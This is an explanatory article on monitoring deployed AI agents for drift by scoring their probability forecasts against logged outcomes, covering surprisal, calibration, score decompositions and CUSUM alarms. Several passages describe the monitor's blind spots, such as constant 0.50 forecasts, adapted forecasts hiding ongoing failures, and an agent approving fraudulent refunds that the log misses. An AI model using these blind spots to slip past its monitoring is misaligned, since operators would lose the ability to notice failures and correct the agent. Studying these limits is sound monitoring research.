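# Rising surprise in an AI agent's outcome log as an early warning of drift after deployment

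## What an outcome log records and how surprise is measured

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling software tools, editing files, querying databases and writing to customers. Most agents today run on a large language model, which reads the situation as text and writes the next action as text. Operators test an agent before they deploy it, but the test conditions do not last. A supplier changes its software, customers start asking for different things, or the agent gets worse at its work, often without producing an error message. Operators usually find out only after enough has gone wrong for them to notice.

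An outcome log might give earlier warning of drift. Before each action, the agent states the probability of an event (a tool call will succeed, a test will pass, a customer will reply), and later the agent or the software around it records the outcome. The forecast is then a resolved prediction, which anyone can score. An agent that understands its surroundings should be wrong about as often as it expects to be. If something changes, it should be wrong more often than it expects, and the log's average surprise should rise. No published experiment seems to have tested exactly this signal on a language-model agent, so the case for it has to rest on related evidence.

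### A log of six lines

An invented support agent for an online shop might leave these lines behind:

| Forecast event | Stated probability | Did it happen? | Surprisal (nats) | Expected surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund call succeeds | 0.95 | yes | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| Order query returns a row | 0.90 | yes | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| Customer replies within a day | 0.60 | no | 0.916 | 0.673 |
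| Edited email template passes its test | 0.80 | yes | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| Address lookup succeeds | 0.95 | no | 2.996 | 0.199 |
| Customer accepts a replacement | 0.70 | yes | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| Average | | | 0.775 | 0.418 |

The surprisal of a line is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to what happened, measured in nats. In the third line, the agent gave a reply a probability of 0.60, and therefore no reply a probability of 0.40. No reply came, so the surprisal is −ln 0.40 = 0.916 nats. A forecast of certainty that comes true has a surprisal of zero, a 50% forecast has a surprisal of 0.693 nats whatever happens, and an outcome that the agent thought impossible has an infinite surprisal. Surprisals of independent events add up, so it makes sense to total the column and take an average.

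Surprisal is called the logarithmic score when it is used to grade forecasters. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this score in 1952. Its sign varies between papers. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the score as a reward, ln p, while Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat it as a penalty, −ln p, which is the surprisal.

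Both works class it as strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating what she believes. For a yes-or-no event, if the agent believes that the customer will accept the replacement with probability q and states p, its expected surprisal is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The derivative with respect to p is zero where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which holds only at p = q. With q = 0.70, the expected surprisal is 0.611 nats if the agent states 0.70, 0.935 if it states 0.95, and 0.693 if it states 0.50. The difference between the expected surprisal from stating p and that from stating q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

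Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. One is the linear score, mentioned by Gneiting and Raftery, which equals the probability the agent gave to what happened. An agent that believes one of two outcomes has probability 0.70 would average 0.58 by reporting that belief and 0.70 by claiming certainty, so the linear score rewards overstating confidence. A proper score gives an agent a reason to be honest only if somebody trains or rewards the agent on it, so scoring the log afterwards creates no such incentive.

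The Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, is also strictly proper. It differs from the logarithmic score in how it treats confident mistakes and outcomes that did not occur. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares forecasts for a football match that Brazil won. One forecaster gave 50% to a win and 50% to a draw; another gave 50%, 30% and 20% to win, draw and loss. Their logarithmic scores are equal, because only the probability of the actual result counts, but the second forecaster gets a better Brier score for spreading the remaining 50% over two outcomes. A forecaster who put everything on a draw loses one point under the Brier score and infinitely many under the logarithmic score. In an outcome log, a single failure after a stated 100% chance of success would therefore make the average logarithmic score infinite, so an operator has to cap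 the stated probabilities. With a cap of 99%, for instance, a failure scores 4.6 nats.

The last column of the table shows the entropy of each forecast, which is the average surprisal to expect if the forecast probability p is correct. It equals p times the surprisal of a yes plus (1 − p) times the surprisal of a no, and it is greatest at p = 0.50 and falls to zero at certainty. The log averaged 0.775 nats against an expected 0.418, but the failed address lookup accounts for almost two thirds of the total. Had it succeeded, the average would have been 0.284, well below expectation, so six entries are far too few to draw a conclusion from.

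Comparing surprise with entropy assumes that the agent is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 80% of the events to which it gives a probability of 0.80 should happen. Gneiting and Raftery distinguish calibration from sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts. A forecaster who always gives the long-run average is calibrated but useless. Language-model agents are often poorly calibrated. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the success probabilities that agents gave for 100 software repairs. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts after the work averaged 73%, against a true success rate of 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's forecasts before the work averaged 99%. An agent that always said 99% and succeeded 22% of the time would log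 an average of 3.6 nats per line from its first day, against an expected 0.06, without any drift. Because surprise can be this high without drift, only a rise in it could be a sign of change.

### What agents have recorded so far

In recent work, the nearest thing to an outcome log is in Hathidara's *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026). A small language-model agent worked through household chores, text games and a simulated shop. With every action, it gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Hathidara scored these numbers against the outcome with the Brier score and trained the agent on the result. During live training on the household chores, the expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and success rate across ten confidence bands) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

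The number, however, was a forecast of whether the whole attempt would succeed, not whether the next step would work. Hathidara chose this because many routes lead to a solution, so "correct" has no clear meaning for a single step. But since all steps of an attempt share one outcome, a failed attempt of thirty steps adds thirty entries marked as failures to the log. A detector that treated these as thirty independent pieces of evidence would raise far too many alarms.

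Surprise also depends on when the agent makes its forecast. In one case that Kaddour and colleagues describe, separate copies of the model put a repair's chance of success at 72% before the work, 78% during it and 92% after it, and a copy told to look for bugs put it at 85%. The repair failed. The surprise from that failure is 1.27, 1.51, 2.53 or 1.90 nats, depending on which forecast the log holds. If an update changes when an agent makes its forecasts, average surprise can change even if the agent works as well as before.

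Measured surprise also depends on what the log counts as the outcome. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built an office agent that predicts how each action will change the company's records and keeps the prediction to compare with the tool's reply. The predictions carry no probabilities, so they have no surprisal, but the work shows how any log can miss an important change. In their example, assigning a piece of equipment to an employee silently changes the equipment's priority, and a later transfer then breaks company policy. The assignment call reports success, so a log that covers only whether the call succeeds would record an expected result and miss the changed priority.

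### Other quantities that go by the name of surprise

An outcome log records an agent's forecasts of events in the world and what then happened. Researchers also use "surprise", or its opposite, "confidence", for measurements taken from a separate model that watches the agent. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) gave an openly available language model the same context as the agent and measured the probability it assigned to the agent's proposed tool call. In another version, they asked the model whether the call was correct and measured the probability of "yes". On 139 hard programming solutions, the probability of "yes" distinguished correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.825, against 0.598 for the agent's own stated confidence. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure; 0.5 is guessing.) Unlike an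 outcome log, this kind of monitor can flag an action before it runs, but it measures whether the action looks odd to another model, not whether a forecast matched events.

The other measure with a similar name is the token surprisal of a language model. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) applies the same formula, −log p, to these probabilities, but the event is a piece of text. After "The capital of France is", "Tokyo" has a higher surprisal than "Paris". Katz notes that spelling alone can change the surprisal, because probability is divided between "Paris" and "PARIS".

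In Hathidara's experiment, low token entropy predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence in all three environments before training. After training, stated confidence was the better predictor. In the simulated shop it reached an AUROC of 0.850, while token entropy reached 0.430, worse than guessing, because token entropy had become lowest on steps that led to failure. Zhao and colleagues, however, found a case where stated numbers did worse. They asked a model for a number from 0 to 100 and also read the probability of its "yes" directly, and the direct reading was better by 0.09 to 0.18 AUROC on five of six datasets. Operators often have to rely on stated numbers anyway, because the commercial interfaces of the leading models hide token probabilities.

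*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) is a borderline case. It computes the token surprisal of a tool's response, once given only the tool's specification and once given the whole course of the task. A crash message can be improbable given the specification alone, whereas a well-formed but false answer may look odd only given the earlier steps. This is close to an outcome log because it measures surprise at what the environment returns, but the agent makes no forecast that could be checked for calibration.

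### Three causes behind one number

Drift is a lasting change in the environment, the tasks or the agent after deployment. It may be abrupt or gradual. A rise in average surprise can have at least three causes, which require different responses.

Surprise may rise because the environment has changed. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test for agents, imitates software updates by reassigning the names of tools between tasks. At a drift setting of 0.50, half of the active functions get new names. An agent that still uses the old names will see calls fail that it expected to work. The benchmark also injects random one-off failures, which are noise rather than drift. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the reusable skills that agents store, notes that a change to an interface or data format can break an unchanged skill, and finds that current systems largely lack proactive drift detection.

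A changed mix of tasks can also raise surprise, and this is misleading because the agent's forecasts may still be perfectly calibrated. If four fifths of the shop agent's forecasts are for tool calls at 0.95 and one fifth are for customer replies at 0.60, its expected surprisal is 0.29 nats per line. Reversing the proportions raises it to 0.58. Gneiting and Raftery warn about this problem when they discuss comparing scores from different sets of situations, since some weather is harder to predict. The obvious remedy is to subtract each forecast's entropy from its surprisal, which gives the excess surprise.

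Silent degradation is a loss of ability that produces no error message or crash. Suppose a provider swaps the model behind a coding agent for a cheaper one. The agent still gives each repair a 0.80 chance of passing the tests, but now only 60% pass. Average surprisal rises from 0.50 to 0.78 nats. An agent may also change through its continuing interaction with its surroundings. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (2026) calls this behavioral drift and distinguishes it from the data shifts familiar from older machine-learning systems.

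The remaining cause is deliberate manipulation. *SoK* observes that an adversary can tamper with the conditions an agent's skills depend on without touching the skills themselves. A dishonest seller might alter the stock feed that a purchasing agent reads, so that orders the agent expected to go through are cancelled. The log would look the same if a careless software update at the seller's end had caused the cancellations.

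### Early enough, and at what price

Three terms from change detection are useful for judging an alarm. The change point is when the process generating the data changes. Detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, from the change point to the alarm. The mean time to false alarm is the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. A detector also needs a reference period, a stretch of normal operation that sets its baseline. If an overconfident agent's surprise held steady at 3.6 nats during that period, that level would become the baseline.

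If the shop agent resolves 50 predictions a day and its detector has a mean time to false alarm of 5,000 observations, the operator should expect a false alarm about every 100 days. A more sensitive setting detects changes sooner but also produces false alarms more often. Every detector has this trade-off, including CUSUM, the classic method that adds up evidence of change until the total crosses a threshold.

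Delay must also be measured by the number of failures before the alarm. If the coding agent's success rate falls from 80% to 60% and the alarm comes forty repairs later, about sixteen repairs will have failed by then, eight more than usual. If every forecast is 0.80, a plain count of failures would work as well as surprisal, because each success adds 0.22 nats and each failure adds 1.61, so average surprisal depends only on the failure rate. Surprisal can give an earlier warning only if the forecasts distinguish safe actions from risky ones or cover small intermediate events that go wrong before the task does. The evidence therefore needs to show whether the alarm comes before failures have accumulated, and with a false alarm rate that an operator can tolerate.

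## What a rise in average surprise can and cannot show

Suppose a support agent gives every tool call a 0.90 chance of success, and 90% of the calls do succeed. Then a supplier changes its software and only 80% succeed, but the agent still states 0.90. Average surprisal rises from 0.325 to 0.545 nats per log line. Most of that rise comes from the outcomes being harder to predict. Even an agent that correctly stated 0.80 would average 0.500 nats, so only about 0.04 nats of the rise comes from the error in the forecasts.

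### Where the extra surprise comes from

With q as the true probability of success and p as the stated one, the formula for expected surprisal, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), rearranges into two parts:

average surprisal = [−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)] + [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The left bracket is the entropy of the outcomes, the average surprisal that remains even for a forecaster who knows the true probability. The right bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the stated probabilities. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score splits this way for any finite number of outcomes.

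In the example, the entropy of the outcomes rises from 0.325 to 0.500 nats and the divergence rises from zero to 0.044. About four fifths of the rise in average surprise is because the tool calls became harder for anyone to predict. An agent that learned of the change at once and switched its forecast to 0.80 would still average 0.500 nats, so the average would stay high even after the forecasts were right again.

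*Who has the best probabilities?* explains the divergence in terms of betting. If the agent were a bookmaker offering odds based on its 0.90, a gambler who knew the true figure and staked optimally would typically see her money grow by about 4.5% per bet. This small edge also limits how quickly any detector can notice the change.

### When surprisal is a failure count in other units

When all forecasts are identical, as in the earlier example of the coding agent at 0.80, average surprisal adds no information beyond the failure rate. If p is the forecast probability of success and f is the share of failures, average surprisal equals −ln p + f ln(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.90, this is 0.105 + 2.197f.

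Surprisal adds information to the failure count when the forecasts vary. Suppose the agent gives 100 actions a 0.99 chance of success and another 100 a 0.60 chance. These forecasts imply about 41 failures, one in the first group and 40 in the second. After a change, six actions in the first group fail and, by luck, only 35 in the second. The failure count is still 41, but total surprisal is 20.9 nats above what the forecasts implied, about four times its standard deviation. A failure has a surprisal of 4.6 nats at 0.99 and only 0.9 at 0.60, so the five extra failures in the first group raise the total by much more than the five fewer failures in the second group lower it.

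A log can also give earlier warning if it covers intermediate steps. For example, a coding agent might make 20 search calls per repair and give each a 0.98 chance of working. Suppose an update cuts the true rate to 0.90, but the agent retries the failed calls and completes as many repairs as before. A log of finished repairs shows no change, while surprisal from the search calls rises by 6.2 nats per repair. The earlier warning comes from recording the calls, and a plain count of failed calls would give the same warning here because all the forecasts are equal. Surprisal also lets an operator add up search calls, test runs and customer replies on a common scale.

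### Subtracting the surprise the agent expected

For a yes-or-no event, excess surprise (surprisal minus the entropy of the forecast) takes a simple form. After a success it is −(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)), and after a failure it is p ln(p/(1 − p)). With y = 1 for a success and y = 0 for a failure, both cases fit one formula:

excess surprise = (p − y) ln(p/(1 − p))

Surprise minus its expected value equals the forecast error, p − y, times the logarithm of the stated odds, so errors count for more when the forecast was more confident. At p = 0.90, a success scores −0.220 nats and a failure scores +1.978. Nine successes and one failure sum to zero, as expected for a calibrated agent.

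The subtraction removes the false alarm that harder tasks would otherwise raise. Say the agent correctly forecasts such tasks at 0.70 instead of 0.90. Average surprisal rises to 0.611 nats, which is higher than the 0.545 of the agent that kept stating 0.90 while its failures doubled. An operator watching the raw average would take the harmless change for the worse one. Average excess surprise is zero for the harder tasks and 0.220 for the faulty forecasts. (It is 0.220 rather than 0.044 because the formula subtracts the entropy of the forecast. The entropy of the outcomes would require knowing q.)

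Forecast evaluators already use this quantity. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2022), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, call the test based on it the entropy test. It checks whether the average difference between realised and expected scores is zero, allowing for correlation between successive forecasts. To demonstrate it, they drew 1,000 pairs of values from a normal distribution with twice the variance that the forecast stated. The realised scores were clearly worse than expected, by a theoretical average of one nat per forecast. A positive average means that the forecaster is overconfident, and they suggest plotting the difference over time to find periods of over- and underconfidence. An operator would do much the same with an outcome log, although they applied the test to economic and financial forecasts after the fact, with no alarm. They recommend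 the entropy test for its clarity, but for the best chance of detecting miscalibration they prefer a test that compares each realised score with the whole distribution of scores the forecast implied.

Excess surprise can miss a loss in an agent's ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones, as a finer version of Bröcker's decomposition shows. He splits the entropy term further, into the entropy of the overall success rate minus the resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate likely successes from unlikely ones. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and succeed 95% of the time, and the other half are hard and succeed 65% of the time. If the agent tells them apart and states 0.95 and 0.65, its surprise averages 0.423 nats. If an update removes that ability and the agent states 0.80 for every task, the average rises to 0.500. The failure rate has not changed, and average excess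 surprise is still zero because 0.80 is the correct overall rate, so only the raw average reveals the loss.

A forecaster can be calibrated but useless, like one who always gives a 50% chance of rain where it rains on half the days. *Calibeating* (2022) contrasts this forecaster, whose Brier score is 0.25, with one who is certain and right every day, whose score is 0.

Real forecasts show the same conflict. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, examined daily forecasts of extreme losses on a stock index future from 2008 to 2022. The crudest of three methods, which used only the past 250 trading days, had the worst (highest) average score, 5.114 against 4.018 for the best, but was the only one to pass the calibration test. The best-scoring method was much better at telling dangerous days from quiet ones but somewhat worse calibrated. Dimitriadis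 and Puke warn that banking rules based on calibration may favour forecasts that react slowly to a crisis. Their score grades a predicted loss threshold instead of a probability, and the study involved no AI agent, but the decomposition has the same three parts.

In a second application, to inflation surveys, Dimitriadis and Puke found that professionals and consumers were about equally well calibrated. The professionals were significantly better at distinguishing high from low inflation, although the difference in average scores was typically not significant. Splitting a score into its components can therefore show a difference that is not clear from the average. This is a reason to track both the raw average and the excess in an outcome log. If only the raw average rises, either the tasks have become harder or the forecasts have become less informative.

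### Changes that leave surprise flat or lower it

The table applies the formulas to several situations. All values are long-run averages per line, in nats.

| Situation | Stated probability | True success rate | Average surprisal | Divergence | Excess surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate falls, forecasts stay | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.545 | 0.044 | 0.220 |
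| Harder tasks, correct forecasts | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent expects to fail, and does | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.199 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent always states 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0 |
| The same agent after a collapse | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0 |
| Hard tasks get harder | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.441 | 0.116 | −0.169 |

An agent that fails 95% of the time and forecasts this accurately has a lower average surprisal than the healthy agent in the top row. This could easily happen if, for example, an agent's database password expires. The first few failed queries are surprising, but an agent that can read its own recent history may soon forecast further failures, and surprise then drops although the queries still fail. The better an agent adapts its forecasts, the shorter the period in which surprise is high. An operator who wants to know whether the work is getting done also has to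 count failures.

Forecasts of 0.50 provide no signal of drift. Their surprisal is always 0.693 nats, and their excess surprise is always zero because the logarithm of even odds is zero. An agent that always forecasts 0.50 could go from 90% success to 20% without changing either average.

When the agent puts the chance of success below 0.50, the effect reverses and more failures lower average surprise. If an agent keeps giving difficult repairs a 0.30 chance of success while its actual success rate drops from 30% to 10%, its average surprisal falls from 0.611 to 0.441 nats. An alarm that responds only to rising surprise would miss this decline, and would go off if the agent improved instead.

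Opposite changes can also cancel out in the average. Suppose an agent states a 0.90 chance of success for two equally common types of task, and the success rate falls to 0.80 for one and rises to 1.00 for the other. Excess surprise is +0.220 nats for the first and −0.220 for the second, so average surprisal stays at 0.325 nats. Keeping a separate log for each type would reveal the problem, but it would require more detectors and therefore produce more false alarms. Knüppel and colleagues describe a related pattern in which forecasters are neither over- nor underconfident on average but often do much better or much worse than they expected. The average doesn't detect this pattern, but a histogram of the realised scores, each ranked against what its forecast implied, is U-shaped.

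Any single number, not just surprisal, discards part of the information. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, argue from work on weather forecasts that each way of condensing a forecast and its outcome exposes some kinds of miscalibration well and others poorly. They recommend using several simple summaries, each aimed at one feature, such as the average level or the spread. For yes-or-no forecasts, the plain error p − y is an obvious companion to excess surprise. It averages +0.20 for the hard tasks that got harder and +0.30 for the hedging agent after its collapse, so it exposes two of the cases that excess surprise misses or misrepresents. It does not help with the canceling tasks.

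Surprise that is too low can also be a warning. If an agent forecasts a 0.90 chance of success 100 times in a row and succeeds every time, the total surprisal is 10.5 nats, against an expected 32.5. If the forecasts were right, the chance of such a run would be about one in 38,000. The agent may have improved, or the software that records outcomes may have broken and now writes "success" every time.

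*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same problem in models that assign probabilities to data such as images. Earlier work had found that these models can give higher probability to unfamiliar data than to their training data. The paper therefore tests whether the probabilities lie in their usual range, which can expose values that are too high as well as too low. Its models scored inputs and did not forecast the outcomes of actions, so the result applies to outcome logs only by analogy, but it does support setting an alarm for unusually low average surprise as well as unusually high.

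### Rival definitions of surprise

Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compare 18 definitions of surprise from brain research and machine learning, including surprisal, which they call Shannon surprise. In their view, an unlikely observation is not enough to show that the world has changed. One also has to ask whether a change would make that observation more likely.

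The Bayes factor surprise measures how strongly an observation suggests that something has changed. It is the observation's probability under a fresh-start belief, the one an agent would return to after a change, divided by its probability under the current belief. If the agent now expects success with probability 0.90 and would start afresh at 0.50, a failure has a Bayes factor of 0.50/0.10 = 5. If the prior chance that something has just changed is 1%, that failure raises it to 4.8%. An event with a probability of 0.10 under both beliefs has a surprisal of 2.3 nats, but its Bayes factor is 1, so it is no evidence of change.

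*Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (2019) shows that the Bayes factor surprise can be calculated from the difference between two Shannon surprises, one under the current belief and one under the fresh-start belief. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that if the fresh-start belief gives every outcome the same probability, the Bayes factor surprise and Shannon surprise rank observations in the same order. For yes-or-no forecasts with a fresh start at 0.50, the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor is surprisal minus 0.693. The choice between the two measures matters when the operator has a more specific idea of what a change would look like.

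Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes an agent's beliefs, calculated as the divergence between its beliefs before and after. It depends on how much experience the agent has. Suppose two agents both state a 0.90 probability of success, one based on ten earlier outcomes and the other on a thousand. A failure has a surprisal of 2.3 nats for both, but its Bayesian surprise is 0.53 nats for the first agent and 0.0045 for the second. This is a serious weakness for monitoring, because the first signs of drift would produce very little Bayesian surprise in an agent that has run normally for a long time. An operator also cannot compute Bayesian surprise from an outcome log, because the log records the stated probability but not the strength of the belief behind it.

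*Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) proposes a confidence-corrected surprise that combines the Shannon and Bayesian measures and grows with the agent's confidence. It compares the agent's current belief with that of an observer who has seen only the latest observation. The same failure scores about 3.4 nats for the novice and 4.9 for the veteran. Successes also score higher for the veteran, so the average rises from about 1.0 to 2.9 nats merely because the agent has gained experience, which would be a false alarm in a drift detector.

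Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, reject both main families of surprise measure. Their example against Shannon surprise is a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit. Each throw is improbable and therefore "surprising", although the thrower understands the board completely and learns nothing. They object that Bayesian surprise responds less to new observations as data accumulate, as with the veteran agent. The dartboard is a good argument against raw surprisal but not against excess surprise, because if all outcomes are equally likely, each one's surprisal equals the entropy and the excess is always zero.

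Their alternative is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing a system's input reduces uncertainty about its output. Mutual information surprise is how much the estimate of this quantity changes after a batch of new observations. The authors derive upper and lower limits for normal variation. An estimate below the lower limit may mean that noise has increased, that the process has changed, or that the system keeps collecting redundant data. An estimate above the upper limit may mean that noise has decreased, that the system has made a discovery, or that it is exploring too aggressively.

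Six simulations tested the idea on a simple function, the last digit of a number. When the new data followed the old rule over a moderately wider range, the measure stayed within its limits. When the outputs were random digits instead, it fell below the lower limit. Cumulative Shannon surprise grew without bound in the random case, but it also did so when the rule still held and the system explored very distant inputs.

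In a larger simulation, ten mobile sensors mapped pollution that spread, decayed and gained a new source every 50 steps. Wang and colleagues compared their method with a drift alarm that discarded old data whenever cumulative Shannon surprise passed 2.3 nats. The alarm was "constantly triggered". With one sampling strategy, the average error was 2.02 without the alarm, 75.63 with it, and 1.53 with their own method.

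The result is stronger evidence against that alarm than against surprisal. A running total of raw surprisal grows even if nothing is wrong. On a log of calibrated forecasts at 0.90, it gains 0.325 nats per line on average and passes 2.3 after about seven lines. The pollution map was also changing constantly, so many of the alarms may have been correct, and the mistake may have been throwing the data away. The experiment did not include an alarm based on excess surprise.

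Mutual information surprise tracks whether a system is still learning how inputs relate to outputs, and it doesn't use stated probabilities. A system counts as normal under this measure if its mutual information is stable, even if the data change. An update that swapped the names of two tools would therefore count as normal, since each name would still determine what happens, but an agent that relied on the old names would fail repeatedly. In practice, the mutual information estimate might dip for a while because it pools old and new data. Excess surprise is a more direct measure of whether an agent's forecasts still hold.

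### Harm without surprise

All these measures concern prediction, and a predictable event can still be harmful. Banerjee and Raju (2026) make this point in *CENTRY*, a proposal for monitoring AI systems during operation. In their design, a separate model predicts what the monitored system will observe and do next. They define population surprise as the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's predictions. Nobody can compute it during operation because the true probabilities are unknown. They define realised surprise as the surprisal of what actually happened. By the decomposition above, realised surprise equals, on average, population surprise plus the entropy of the events, so a high value may reflect either a poor model or an unpredictable situation.

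Banerjee and Raju's system, CENTRY, uses surprise to select what to examine more closely, and bases its interventions on separate estimates of risk from the data, the hardware and the model. They do not treat surprise itself as a measure of risk, since an unexpected interaction may be benign and a harmful one may be statistically ordinary. CENTRY is a theoretical framework with an illustrative example, so it does not measure how often harm goes unnoticed because it is statistically ordinary.

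Suppose a support agent has started to approve fraudulent refund claims. It gives each refund call a 0.95 chance of success, and 95% of the calls succeed. Its average surprisal is 0.199 nats and its excess surprise is zero, even though the shop loses money on every fraudulent claim. For the log to reveal the fraud, the agent would have to forecast something that fraud changes, such as whether the returned goods will arrive. Even then, a fraudster who knew which events the agent predicts could try to leave those unchanged.

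## How a detector turns surprise into an alarm, and how long it takes

An operator who records excess surprise still needs a rule for when to act on it. The rule must distinguish a lasting rise from a run of bad luck, and it will sometimes be wrong. Statisticians have studied this problem since factories began charting product quality in the 1920s, and for simple cases they know how quickly a detector can catch a lasting change at a given rate of false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using this theory to monitor deployed language models, for example by running a change detector on the scores from a calibration check.

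### Why a moving average is a poor detector

The obvious rule is to average the surprisal of the latest log lines and sound an alarm when the average passes a fixed limit. For the support agent that keeps stating 0.90 while its success rate falls from 90% to 80%, average surprisal rises by 0.22 nats. But the average over 20 lines varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.147 nats, so the rise is only 1.5 standard deviations. If the operator sets the alarm to sound at seven or more failures in 20, a normal window has a 0.24% chance of triggering it, but a window after the change has only an 8.7% chance.

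A longer window is less noisy but reacts more slowly. With a 200-line window, the standard deviation of the average is 0.047 nats. But 50 lines after the change, three quarters of the window is still old data, so the average has risen by only 0.055 nats.

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) classes any test on a sliding window as a form of Shewhart chart, a control chart devised for industry. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) describe the chart's weakness as "information loss", because it ignores everything outside the current window. They also note that it has the best chance of raising the alarm at the moment of the change. That makes it a reasonable choice for detecting a total breakdown, but less suited to a small, lasting change, which becomes visible only as evidence adds up.

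### Building CUSUM

CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of evidence. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies it to several channels of surprise from language-model agents.

For each log line, CUSUM divides the probability of the outcome after a change by its probability in normal operation, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. If the success rate is 0.90 before the change and 0.80 after it, a failure adds ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.693 and a success adds ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118. Each increment equals the surprisal of the outcome under the old success rate minus its surprisal under the new one. The average increment is −0.037 per line in normal operation and +0.044 after the change, which is the divergence between the two success rates.

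The total never goes below zero. Without this floor, 1,000 normal lines would take it to about −37, and after a change it would need more than 800 lines just to climb back to zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold, h. Twelve lines of a log might run like this:

| Line | Outcome | Increment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | failure | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | success | −0.118 | 0.575 |
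| 3 | success | −0.118 | 0.457 |
| 4 | success | −0.118 | 0.339 |
| 5 | success | −0.118 | 0.221 |
| 6 | success | −0.118 | 0.103 |
| 7 | success | −0.118 | 0 |
| 8 | success | −0.118 | 0 |
| 9 | failure | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 | failure | +0.693 | 1.386 |
| 11 | success | −0.118 | 1.268 |
| 12 | failure | +0.693 | 1.961 |

Six successes cancel the first failure. The three failures near the end are too close together to be cancelled this way, so the total rises. It is still below the alarm threshold of 3.9, but three more failures in a row would trigger an alarm. The best estimate of the change point would then be just after line 8, where the total was last zero.

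*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) gives an equivalent recipe: add 1 for each failure and subtract a fixed reference value on every line. With a reference value of 0.145, the total tends to rise only if more than 14.5% of calls fail. An operator can get the same detector from excess surprise by subtracting a further 0.1 nats on every line. At a stated success probability of 0.90, each failure then adds 1.878 and each success subtracts 0.320, which are the CUSUM increments multiplied by about 2.7. Without the extra 0.1 subtraction, the total would not drift downwards in normal operation.

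If the forecasts vary, the operator has to specify how a change would affect each one. Hospitals have the same problem because some patients are more likely to die than others. According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), the first major use of CUSUM for yes-or-no outcomes outside industry was to check whether a surgeon's mortality rate had risen. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a program that takes each patient's risk from a statistical model and tests whether the odds of death have doubled. If an agent's odds of failure also doubled, a failure would add 0.683 to the total when the forecast chance of success was 0.99, and 0.357 when it was 0.60. A success would subtract 0.010 in the first case and 0.336 in the second.

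### The best possible delay

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved that no detector can do much better than CUSUM when false alarms are rare. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, set out the result. Lorden considered all detectors whose mean time to false alarm is at least some number γ, and judged each by its worst average delay, taken over every possible change point and every possible history before it. As γ grows, the smallest achievable delay approaches

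delay ≈ ln γ / I

where I is the divergence, the average evidence per observation after the change. CUSUM with a threshold of ln γ achieves it.

The first half of the proof treats CUSUM as a collection of simpler tests. A new test starts at every log line, adds up the increments from that line on, and stops if its sum reaches ln γ. If nothing has changed, each test has at most a 1/γ chance of ever stopping. CUSUM alarms as soon as any of them stops, and Lorden showed that without a change the first alarm takes at least γ observations on average. After a change, CUSUM is on average no slower than the test that started at the change point. That test's sum grows by I per line on average, so it needs about ln γ / I lines. The harder half of the proof shows that no other detector can beat this rate.

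Lorden's theorem holds only in the limit of very rare false alarms. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for every γ, provided the threshold gives a mean time to false alarm of exactly γ.

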